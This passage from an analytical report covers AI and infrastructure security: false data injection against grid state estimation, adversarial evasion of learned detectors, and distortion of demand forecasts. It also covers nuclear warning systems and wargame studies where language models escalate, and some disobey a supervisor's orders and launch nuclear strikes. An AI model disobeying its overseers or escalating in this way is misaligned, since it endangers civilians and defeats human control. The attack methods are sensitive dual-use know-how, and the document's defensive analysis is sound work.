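A hostile government also has to consider its own losses. A lasting crash in the United States would cut demand for Chinese exports and reduce the value of China's American investments. Russia has had fewer such ties since the West imposed sanctions, and North Korea has hardly any. But even North Korea needs a working market to sell the cryptocurrency it steals. The Atlantic Council article cites an estimate that hackers linked to the country stole over $2 billion of it in 2025. Sabotage would make more sense for a country already at war that expected to lose access to foreign markets anyway.

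## Power grids: false meter readings and the 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. Its operators work far from most of the equipment and rely on meter readings to decide which generators to run and which lines should carry less power, so an attacker who falsifies the readings can mislead them without touching a power line. The best-known method evades a statistical check on the readings that doesn't use AI. Engineers have since proposed trained models as a better check, and utilities use other models to forecast demand, but researchers have deceived both kinds in simulations.

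### How operators work out the state of the grid

A large grid has hundreds of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A common simplified model describes the state of the grid with one number per bus. This number, the voltage angle, is how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of the voltage at a chosen reference bus. Power flows along a line from the end with the larger angle to the end with the smaller, in proportion to the difference. Operators who know all the angles can therefore calculate the flow on every line and check whether the rest of the grid would keep working if one line failed.

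Most meters measure power, so software has to work backwards from their readings to the angles. Engineers call this state estimation, and the simplified model is:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The readings are *z*, the unknown angles are *x* and the meters' errors are *e*. *H* is a table of numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. Engineers calculate it from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predicted readings, *Hx̂*, and the real ones, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

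Because there are more meters than unknowns, a faulty meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others. The software measures the mismatch as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings, *z*, and the readings implied by its estimate, *Hx̂*. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software commonly discards the reading that fits worst and estimates again.

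In an example grid with three buses, one bus is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have unknown angles *x*1 and *x*2. Three lines connect the buses, and their meters read *x*1, *x*2 and *x*1 − *x*2. Readings of (2, 1, 1) fit exactly, with *x*1 = 2 and *x*2 = 1.

Suppose the first meter now reads 2.5. The first two readings imply a difference of 1.5, but the third meter still reads 1, so no pair of angles fits all three. The best fit is *x*1 = 2.33 and *x*2 = 1.17, which differs from each reading by about 0.17 and gives a mismatch of about 0.29. The software detects the error if the mismatch exceeds a threshold, which has to allow for ordinary errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.26 causes a false alarm in about one check in 100, and the software detects the faulty reading because 0.29 is above that threshold.

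### False readings that fit

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can choose errors that this check never detects. The attacker adds a list of false amounts, *a*, to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the result looks exactly like the readings from a grid whose angles really had changed by *c*. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the differences between the readings and the predictions become:

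(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The false amounts cancel out, so the mismatch stays the same. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold.

In the three-bus grid, an attacker who wants *x*1 to look 0.5 higher chooses *c* = (0.5, 0). Then *a* = (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the readings change from (2, 1, 1) to (2.5, 1, 1.5). The new readings fit *x*1 = 2.5 and *x*2 = 1 exactly, so the mismatch is zero. Changing a second reading to match removes the contradiction left by changing only one.

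If the line between the two buses can safely carry 1.2 units, the false reading of 1.5 looks like an overload, and the operator may pay for more expensive generation elsewhere to relieve a line that is carrying only 1. Hiding a real overload is more dangerous. If the true readings are (2.5, 1, 1.5) and the attacker changes them to (2, 1, 1), the operator sees nothing wrong while the line overheats. If the line fails, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too.

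Operators have missed such trouble even when there was no attack. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Liu and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had failed, and the regional coordinator's state estimator was not working for much of the afternoon. Power lines sagged into trees and shut down while the staff who could have reduced the load on the lines did not know how serious the situation was.

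An attacker can also add errors that do not fit, as long as the mismatch stays below the threshold. For example, raising only the first reading from 2 to 2.4 moves the estimate of *x*1 to about 2.27 but leaves a mismatch of 0.23, below the threshold of 0.26. A longer version of the paper with the same title (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) combines such errors with the main attack to increase its effect.

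### What the attacker must know and reach

The attacker needs to know *H* and to control the right meters. In simulations on standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses, controlling four meters was always enough to cause some undetected error. The number is small because most buses connect to only a few others. In these test grids, the angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the flow measured at each end of the line and the total power entering the network at each of the two buses. But an error at the edge of the network may not matter much to the operator.

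Choosing where the error appears takes more work. The largest test grid had 1,122 meters, and ten were enough to falsify most single angles. Falsifying ten angles at once took 55 to 140 meters. These figures assume the attacker can pick the most useful meters. When Liu and colleagues picked meters at random, they had to control 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

Knowledge of a grid's layout and access to its meters are both hard to get. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2011 version of their paper that the layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that normally only the control centre has an up-to-date copy. Many meters are inside guarded substations. An attacker who broke into the control centre's computers could copy the layout and change the readings after they arrived. Someone who could watch many meters for long enough might not need the layout,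 because they could use how the readings rise and fall together to work out which combinations of false readings would fit.

Liu and colleagues add that their simplified model is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the harm, and that experienced operators may notice something odd. The inaccuracy is weak protection, because *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Yexiang Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives a version of the attack for the full model. For that version, the attacker also needs a good estimate of the grid's current state.

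A utility does not have to protect every meter. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of basic measurements, which is just enough readings to determine all the unknowns. In the three-bus grid, any two meters will do, because an attacker who controls only the remaining one cannot make a matching change elsewhere. Protecting only one is not enough. If the utility protects only the third meter, the attacker can raise the other two by 0.5 each, and the false readings (2.5, 1.5, 1) fit perfectly.

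In the 300-bus grid, this means protecting about 300 of the 1,122 meters. A utility can also install devices that measure some of the angles directly, then compare those measurements with the estimate. Yexiang Chen and colleagues describe such upgrades as expensive, which is one reason for interest in software that could detect false data using the existing meters. Encrypting the readings helps against someone who changes them on the way to the control centre, but not against an intruder already inside it.

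### Detectors that learn

False readings of the form *Hc* obey the physics of the network, so a detector needs another way to find them. A trained model can learn the usual states of a particular grid. Suppose *x*1 has been about twice *x*2 on almost every day in the three-bus grid's records. The model may flag the false state (2.5, 1) because it departs from that pattern, even though it fits the meter readings. The model may also flag a real but unusual event, such as the sudden loss of a power station, when the operator most needs to trust the meters.

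Yexiang Chen's team tested such detectors on simulated grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector and had it search for the smallest extra change that would make the detector classify false readings as normal. Researchers use the same kind of evasion attack against cameras, but here the extra change also had to be of the form *Hc*, or the old mismatch check would have caught it.

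The team gave four detectors different fixed defences, including training on examples of evasion. The detectors classified about 90 to 99% of normal readings and ordinary false data correctly, but caught none of the attacks adapted to them. This is a worst case, because few attackers would know so much about the detectors. But it shows that a high score against ordinary false data is little evidence of how a detector would perform against a determined opponent, as with KataGo's record against ordinary players.

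Two other defences that varied the models did better, catching between 72% and 92% of the adapted attacks. The team's own proposal changes the grid as well as the detector. It uses devices on some lines to alter their reactance, a property that affects how power divides between routes. This changes *H*, so false data that fitted the old *H* may no longer fit. Ten models, trained in slightly different ways, then vote on whether the readings are genuine. The operator replaces these models whenever the line settings change.

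The combination caught more than 99% of adapted attacks on all three grids, while voting alone caught at most 94.2%. It raised the cost of generating electricity on the smallest grid by about 0.1%. But this test was easier than the one the fixed detectors failed, because the attacker knew the line settings and detector from before the change, whereas the attacker who beat the fixed detectors knew the current ones. An intruder in the control centre who could read the new settings might get far more than 1% of attacks past the detector.

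False alarms are a problem here too. If a control centre checked its readings every five minutes, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings would raise about three false alarms a day. Operators would need a quick way to check each alarm, such as comparing it with readings from a few well-protected meters.

A detector that an attacker can fool may still reduce the damage. In the simulations, the attacker had to weaken large falsifications more than small ones to get them past the detector. The practical benefit is unknown because all the readings were synthetic. Real grids have delayed messages and faulty data, and Yexiang Chen and colleagues leave tests under those conditions to future work.

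### Distorting a demand forecast

Distorting a demand forecast may require less access, because the temperature forecast it uses usually comes from a weather service outside the utility. Demand depends heavily on temperature because people use electricity for heating and cooling. Operators use the demand forecast to decide a day ahead which power stations to have ready, since large ones can take hours to start.

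In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Yize Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three kinds of neural network to forecast electricity demand, using Swiss demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. With correct temperatures, the average forecast error was 1.5 to 1.7%. They then let an attacker who didn't know the model's parameters change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C).

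The attacker either used a substitute model trained on the same historical data or queried the real model, raising and lowering one temperature at a time to see how the forecast moved. The forecast error rose to between 9 and 13%, and querying the real model worked slightly better. Even a change of 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, in a country where demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

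The team simulated the effect on a simplified grid with seven generators. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator started power stations it didn't need, which wasted money. Lowering the forecast was worse because it left the operator with too few stations ready. Over ten simulated weeks, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27 to 31% of days, depending on the method. On 86 to 90% of days, the available stations could not change their output fast enough to follow demand.

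The cause is the small reserve, which the team set at 3% of forecast demand. For a forecast of 8,000 megawatts, the reserve is 240 megawatts, but a false temperature could make the forecast wrong by more than 1,000 megawatts.

A real operator would probably avoid most of these power cuts. The simulation left out the transmission network, and a real utility can correct its plan during the day or buy power from neighbouring countries. The substitute model was also trained on the same data as the real one, and Yize Chen and colleagues accept that other data could make the first method less effective. The attacker would still have to break into the weather service or change its messages in transit. The experiment is also seven years old. It shows that an accurate forecast can be fragile, but the number of simulated power cuts is a poor guide to how many would really happen.

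Defending against this attack could be inexpensive. A temperature wrong by 2°C looks plausible, but a demand forecast 10% below that of a simpler method should prompt a check. A second, independent weather service would also help, especially if neighbouring utilities all rely on the same provider. Otherwise, a single break-in could mislead them all on the same cold evening, when none would have much power to spare for the others.

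### What AI does in utilities today

Of AI's uses in power grids, forecasting has the longest record. In 2019, Yize Chen's team described neural networks as well established in short-term demand forecasting. The best official overview of other uses is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre. They wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and cyber agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

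The guidance arranges its examples of AI by how close they are to the physical equipment. The last column of the table is an inference about what a wrong output could do.

| Part of the operation | Examples of AI use | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers attached to equipment | Small trained models that spot abnormal readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | Make equipment act wrongly before anyone notices |
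| Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert operators | Miss a fault or distract staff with false alarms |
| Supervision of a whole site | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance or recommend actions | Lead to a breakdown, a needless replacement or a bad decision |
| Business offices | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data | Produce a bad plan or leak sensitive data |

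Some of these examples are potential rather than established uses, and the agencies give no figures for how many utilities have adopted any of them. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models are typically used nearer the equipment, and language models are mostly used in offices. Only some modern controllers run trained models. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI mainly forecasts and advises, but it does not show how often AI controls equipment without approval.

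A utility may also acquire AI without choosing to. The agencies report that suppliers increasingly build it into industrial devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys a new controller could come to depend on a model running on someone else's computers, possibly abroad, and could give attackers a new route into its network.

### The advice of December 2025

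The agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers every kind of critical infrastructure, including water plants and factories, and has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its risks and the training staff will need. The second is to decide whether a given use of AI is justified and whether an older, simpler tool would do the job. The third is to make named people responsible for the system and to test it, at first away from live equipment. The fourth is to build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

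The agencies warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes and its data stop resembling the training data. A grid's data shift whenever customers add solar panels or a power station closes. The agencies recommend continuing to retrain the model on new readings. But retraining also gives an attacker a chance to poison the data, so a utility that does this needs some readings it trusts, such as those from its protected meters, to check the new data against.

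The agencies also warn that someone who manipulates an AI system could use it to bypass the safety processes that prevent explosions, floods and electric shocks. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. This is rightly stricter than their advice on predictive models. Engineers can test a model that predicts generator faults against years of records because it has one narrow task, but a language model can be wrong in far more ways than anyone could test.

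The 2025 guidance protects against both risks mainly by limiting what AI can do. It recommends that operators give AI little active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where a model changes control settings, it suggests using fixed safety limits and readings from other sensors to bring in a person. For tasks that take a fraction of a second, such as disconnecting a line after a short circuit, only a fixed limit that works without the model can act in time.

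The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. In their invented example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, using a model that can read data from the equipment but not change anything. An attacker who took over this model could not use it to switch off the generator. The attacker could still make it recommend replacing a healthy part or ignoring a failing one, so the agencies advise logging its outputs and watching for unusual predictions.

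Much of this advice would not stop the forecasting attack. A demand forecast can run on an office computer with no connection to the control equipment. Having a human approve the resulting schedule would satisfy the advice on human oversight, but that person would be approving a plan based on false temperatures, much as commanders acted on the false report about the Chinese ship.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They advise companies to set minimum performance levels in advance, so that the older system takes over when the AI falls below them, and to include attacks on AI in their emergency plans. They also suggest contracts that let operators switch off AI features in a supplier's product. They want staff to practise checking a model's output by other means, such as a voltage reading or the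 sound of a machine.

The guidance is voluntary. Ten months after publication, there appears to be no public survey of how many utilities follow it. Its effect would be hard to measure anyway, because many of its measures are ordinary good practice that some companies had already adopted. The easiest first step for a regulator would be to ask each utility for a list of the AI in its control systems, which the guidance already recommends keeping, and the date when staff last ran those systems without AI. The answers would show whether utilities have fallback modes in practice or only in their emergency plans.

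### The attacks on Ukraine and Poland

The known attacks on electricity systems suggest that utilities have more urgent problems than AI. In December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. Months earlier, they had emailed infected attachments to staff, and they later used stolen passwords to enter the control systems. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, using the same remote controls as the operators. They also wiped computers and disabled communication equipment to slow the repairs. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

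In December 2016, malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Its makers had programmed it to send commands in the formats that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to operate the controls during the attack. Building it took specialised knowledge of industrial protocols but no knowledge of machine learning.

The attack on Poland came on 29 December 2025, less than four weeks after the agencies published their guidance. The attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They got into the farms through poorly protected devices connected to the internet, and some of the equipment still had its default passwords. They damaged controllers and cut the farms' communications with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity,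 and the heating stayed on.

None of the three attacks is known to have depended on AI in the target. The attackers did not need to deceive a trained model, because they could send commands or destroy equipment directly. A utility with limited money should therefore start by securing its passwords and internet connections and separating its office network from its control network. These measures would make false data injection harder too, since the attacker must first gain access to the meters or the control centre.

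Three attacks are too few to show that opponents will always prefer the direct method. Operators notice an opened breaker at once and can close it again. False readings might mislead them for longer, or hide an overload until it spread. They would also suit an attacker who wanted the damage to look like an accident. As utilities fix their simplest weaknesses and let AI control more equipment, indirect attacks could become more attractive. So far, there is no public case of an attacker causing a blackout by deceiving a utility's AI.

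AI may already affect grid security indirectly. Ukraine recovered quickly from the 2015 attack because its staff still knew how to run the grid by hand. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose such skills. A utility whose staff had lost them might take days to recover from an attack that Ukraine overcame in hours, even if the attackers never touched the AI. Regular drills with the AI switched off would prepare staff equally well for a stolen password, a false forecast or an ordinary software fault.

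## Nuclear warning and command: false alarms and limits on automation

Leaders deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons rely on distant instruments, as grid operators do, but they have only minutes and can't undo a mistake. An intercontinental missile flies between Russia and the United States in about 30 minutes. Both countries keep some missiles ready for launch on warning. This means firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

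### The alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of satellites that looked for the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American silos. A computer reported one launch, with its highest level of confidence, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

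Petrov said in later interviews that he judged the alarm false partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the new satellites, and specialists watching the satellite's images saw no missile. He telephoned his superiors to report a malfunction, though he later put his confidence at no better than 50-50. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, found nothing. Investigators eventually attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

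The system was automated but contained no modern AI. It could measure brightness but had no information about American strategy or its own poor record. Invented figures show how much this context can matter. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000. An alarm would then have about a 9% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, the chance that a five-missile alarm is real drops to about 0.2%.

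Petrov's reasoning would be dangerous as a fixed rule, because an attacker who knew of it could begin with five missiles aimed at command posts. It would also be little help with an alarm about North Korea, which has a small arsenal. A trained model might learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Its developers would have to train it on missile tests and simulations, and the simulations would contain assumptions about how an attack would begin.

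Accounts differ on how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov had no authority to fire anything. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, writes that he chose not to report the alarm, but by his own account he reported it as false. He also told the Washington Post that the equipment had already alerted the general staff automatically. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that neither superpower would have launched on the basis of a single warning system. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

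Russia had an interest in making its safeguards look sound, but its argument is partly convincing, since the radars would soon have contradicted the satellites. Petrov kept a false confirmation from reaching leaders who feared a surprise attack and might not have waited for the radars, though he probably did not stop a launch already under way.

### Where AI may enter nuclear command

Militaries could use AI in several parts of NC3, the command system for nuclear weapons. A model could distinguish missile exhaust from glare in satellite data, or combine satellite and radar reports into one warning. Planners could use AI to compare targets and routes, and engineers could use it to send messages around damaged links or detect network intruders.

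Governments reveal little about the AI they use in nuclear warning and command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect all the armed forces' command systems. AI is central to how the plan would analyse incoming information, and one of the plan's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This shows that the Pentagon wants to link NC3 to this AI-supported network, but not that a trained model already processes nuclear warnings. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could inform nuclear decisions faster but must never make them.

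Automation of nuclear forces predates modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to act. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Steering a weapon is a separate task from deciding to launch it, and no government has publicly admitted giving the launch decision to a trained model.

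### How AI outside nuclear forces can raise the risk

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, identifies three ways AI used by conventional forces could make nuclear war more likely.

If AI software helps both armies find and strike targets faster, leaders could have less time to work out what each strike means before the next one. The effect should be worst in countries that could launch nuclear weapons within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to act on a mistake.

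AI could also bias the advice leaders receive without ever recommending an attack, because a system that only describes events still selects which ones to display and how to word them. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether an enemy intends to fire one. A missile's path follows the laws of physics, and developers can check their predictions against thousands of flights, but they have few examples of leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war with which to check predictions of intent.

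SIPRI's third concern is retaliatory forces. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack, usually with submarines or mobile missiles that are hard to find. AI that searches satellite pictures or sonar recordings could make them easier to find. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three RAND workshops on this question. One group thought AI could allow a country to track an enemy's launchers. Another, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, replied that the enemy could deceive the tracking software.

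Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system could be destabilising even if it didn't work, as long as the other side believed it did. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly safe in the near term, so the pressure would fall mainly on countries with smaller forces, such as Pakistan and North Korea.

Some evidence suggests that conventional drones already affect nuclear policy. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and in 2024 Russia added drones to the list of aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. But Russia would have objected to those strikes whether or not the drones used AI, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. SIPRI's three mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of them adds to the risk.

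### When conventional and nuclear forces share equipment

Nuclear and conventional forces often use the same equipment, a condition called entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either kind. An attack on such equipment meant only to weaken conventional forces can therefore look like preparation for nuclear war.

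In a hypothetical scenario, countries A and B are fighting a conventional war. A's missile defences use an AI model that predicts where B's conventional missiles will land. The model gets its data from the same satellites that would warn A of a nuclear attack. B has a small nuclear force on mobile launchers.

| Event | How B sees it | How A sees it |
|---|---|---|
| B disables the ground station that sends satellite data to A's model | A limited attack that will help conventional missiles get through | The loss of nuclear warning, which might come just before a nuclear strike |
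| A moves its nuclear bombers to other airfields | Preparation for a nuclear attack | Protection against a surprise attack |
| B's surveillance model flags the bombers, and B moves its launchers out of their bases | Protection against a surprise attack | Preparation for the strike that B blinded the satellites to hide |
| A attacks the launchers with conventional missiles | The start of a campaign to disarm B, which may have to use its weapons or lose them | A limited strike to prevent nuclear war |

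Both governments want to avoid nuclear war, and each step looks defensive to the side that takes it. AI makes the satellite data more useful for conventional defence, which gives B a reason to attack the ground station. It also alerts B's leaders to A's bombers sooner.

The sequence could stop at any point. A's radars might show that no missiles are coming, or B might explain over a hotline what it attacked and why. B might also leave the ground station alone because it knows that A uses the station for nuclear warning, so entanglement can protect equipment as well as endanger it. A could avoid much of the problem by using separate satellites for each purpose, but a second network would be very expensive. A cheaper step would be to build a second ground station only for nuclear warning.

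### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what advice language models might give in a crisis by having them play national leaders or advise those leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model controlled eight countries, and the team tested five models in turn. The copies chose from 27 actions over a 14-day crisis, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz note that violent or nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models.

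Newer models have shown similar problems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations with three models, all of which broke the rule against targeting civilian objects. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions the game offered. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because random accidents built into the game escalated its chosen actions. Parts of the paper nevertheless describe both outcomes as GPT-5.2's own decisions.

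The rules help explain these results because they rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8 to 22%.

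These figures are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The two sides in Payne's games together averaged about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as Payne's scoring rules or the way each side reacted to the other.

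### How wording changes the advice

The same model can give very different advice when the details of the question change. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. With a deadline, the most extreme action it typically took in a game rose from nuclear posturing to threatening an all-out strike. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

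*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the same game in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In another test with English prompts, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. But Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate, which removes the main reason a real leader would hesitate.

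In the escalation scenarios from Jensen and colleagues, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may not reflect bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. It is harder to justify a model giving different answers to the same question. When each escalation question was asked five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

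An opponent might be able to exploit this sensitivity without tampering with the model. A forged message with a false deadline could make the model's advice more aggressive, although nobody appears to have tested such an attack on a military system.

### Comparison with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best comparison of language models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each version of the test. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

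The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts', but all three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' answers, so they were poor at imitating differences between people. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than people. SIPRI cites the experiment by Rivera and colleagues for the claim that models often choose more escalatory options than humans, but that experiment had no human players.

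Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, so nobody knows whether experts would have chosen nuclear use more or less often than the models. Their multiple-choice format also left out steps that leaders could take, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

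These experiments can't predict what a government would do in a real crisis, when advisers would argue with one another and a leader could reject the software's advice. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, which could make its advice better or worse. But the experiments do show that a commander who asks a model the same question twice may get different answers.

### Promises to keep humans in control

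In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or arrange inspections. Congress included a similar principle in the defence act for 2025 but set no penalty for violating it. Under this policy, AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, or the checks that those orders are genuine.

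The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022. It covers actions critical to "informing" decisions about nuclear weapons as well as to carrying out those decisions, so it could apply to warning systems. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised some form of human control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another on AI in nuclear command a year later. The United States and Russia voted against the second, even though both have promised human control. Neither resolution is binding. Older nuclear limits are also weakening, since New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

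A treaty on human control would be difficult to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier treaty used neutron measurements to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement can show how much a general relies on an AI model. Inspectors could examine the software, but no nuclear state is likely to open its command system to a rival, and that state could change it after the inspectors left.

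### What a human can do about false information

A rule that a person must order any launch protects against a machine firing on its own, but it protects much less against a person acting on false information. A president who ordered retaliation for an attack that never happened would still be complying with the Lima statement.

Corrupted information could remove each of the clues that helped Petrov. A false warning might show hundreds of missiles, and operators would trust a system that had worked well for years. If AI cleaned up the satellite images before anyone saw them, specialists would have no separate picture to check the warning against.

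On 9 November 1979, a training exercise got into the live US warning system by mistake, and screens in several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more missiles would have failed here, because the exercise simulated the sort of attack that officers expected. They discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars directly.

A warning centre that adopts AI should keep the original sensor feeds and staff who can read them. SIPRI also recommends several layers of human authorisation. These would stop a reckless individual, but not an error in a report that all the officials giving authorisation rely on. In France, Russia and the United States, a single leader can order a launch, so any disagreement has to reach that person within minutes.

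More time to decide may be the most reliable protection against false alarms. A country that doesn't plan to launch on warning can wait to see whether any warheads land, so even a very convincing false alarm would do less harm. The risk of waiting is that a real attack might destroy the country's missiles in their silos, or kill its leaders before they could respond.

### The case for better warning

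AI might also have prevented some of these alarms. A model that compared the satellite's position with the sun's might have recognised the conditions that caused Oko's false alarm in 1983, and one that compared the warning screens with the raw sensor data might have caught the 1979 error in seconds. Geist and Lohn accept that an AI adviser, if proven effective, could make war less likely by reducing human error and miscalculation. Earlier detection would also give officers more time to check warnings, provided governments did not use the extra minutes to plan faster launches.

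It is hard to prove that such a system works. To be 95% confident that false alarms will occur less than once a century on average, a government would need about 300 years of operation without one. Engineers can test the system on simulated attacks instead, but a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, and Oko's designers had evidently not allowed for that reflection.

The case for AI is strongest for narrow tasks such as distinguishing rocket exhaust from sunlight, where rocket launches and missile tests provide real examples and a second type of sensor can check the answer. The case is much weaker for judging an enemy's intentions. Many experts at the RAND workshops also worried that an opponent could hack even a very capable AI adviser, poison its training data or manipulate the information it receives.

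An attacker could exploit a model that filters out false alarms by making real missiles look like glare. How much this matters depends on the country's forces. If its submarines would survive an attack, it could still retaliate after missing the warning, so it can accept a filter that is slow to raise the alarm. That would be much harder for a country with only a few vulnerable missiles.

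## What the cases share, where they differ and what they imply for the risk of war

The table compares one case from each of the seven fields.

| Case | Type | Layer affected | Access needed | Could the victim tell? | Time to recover | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
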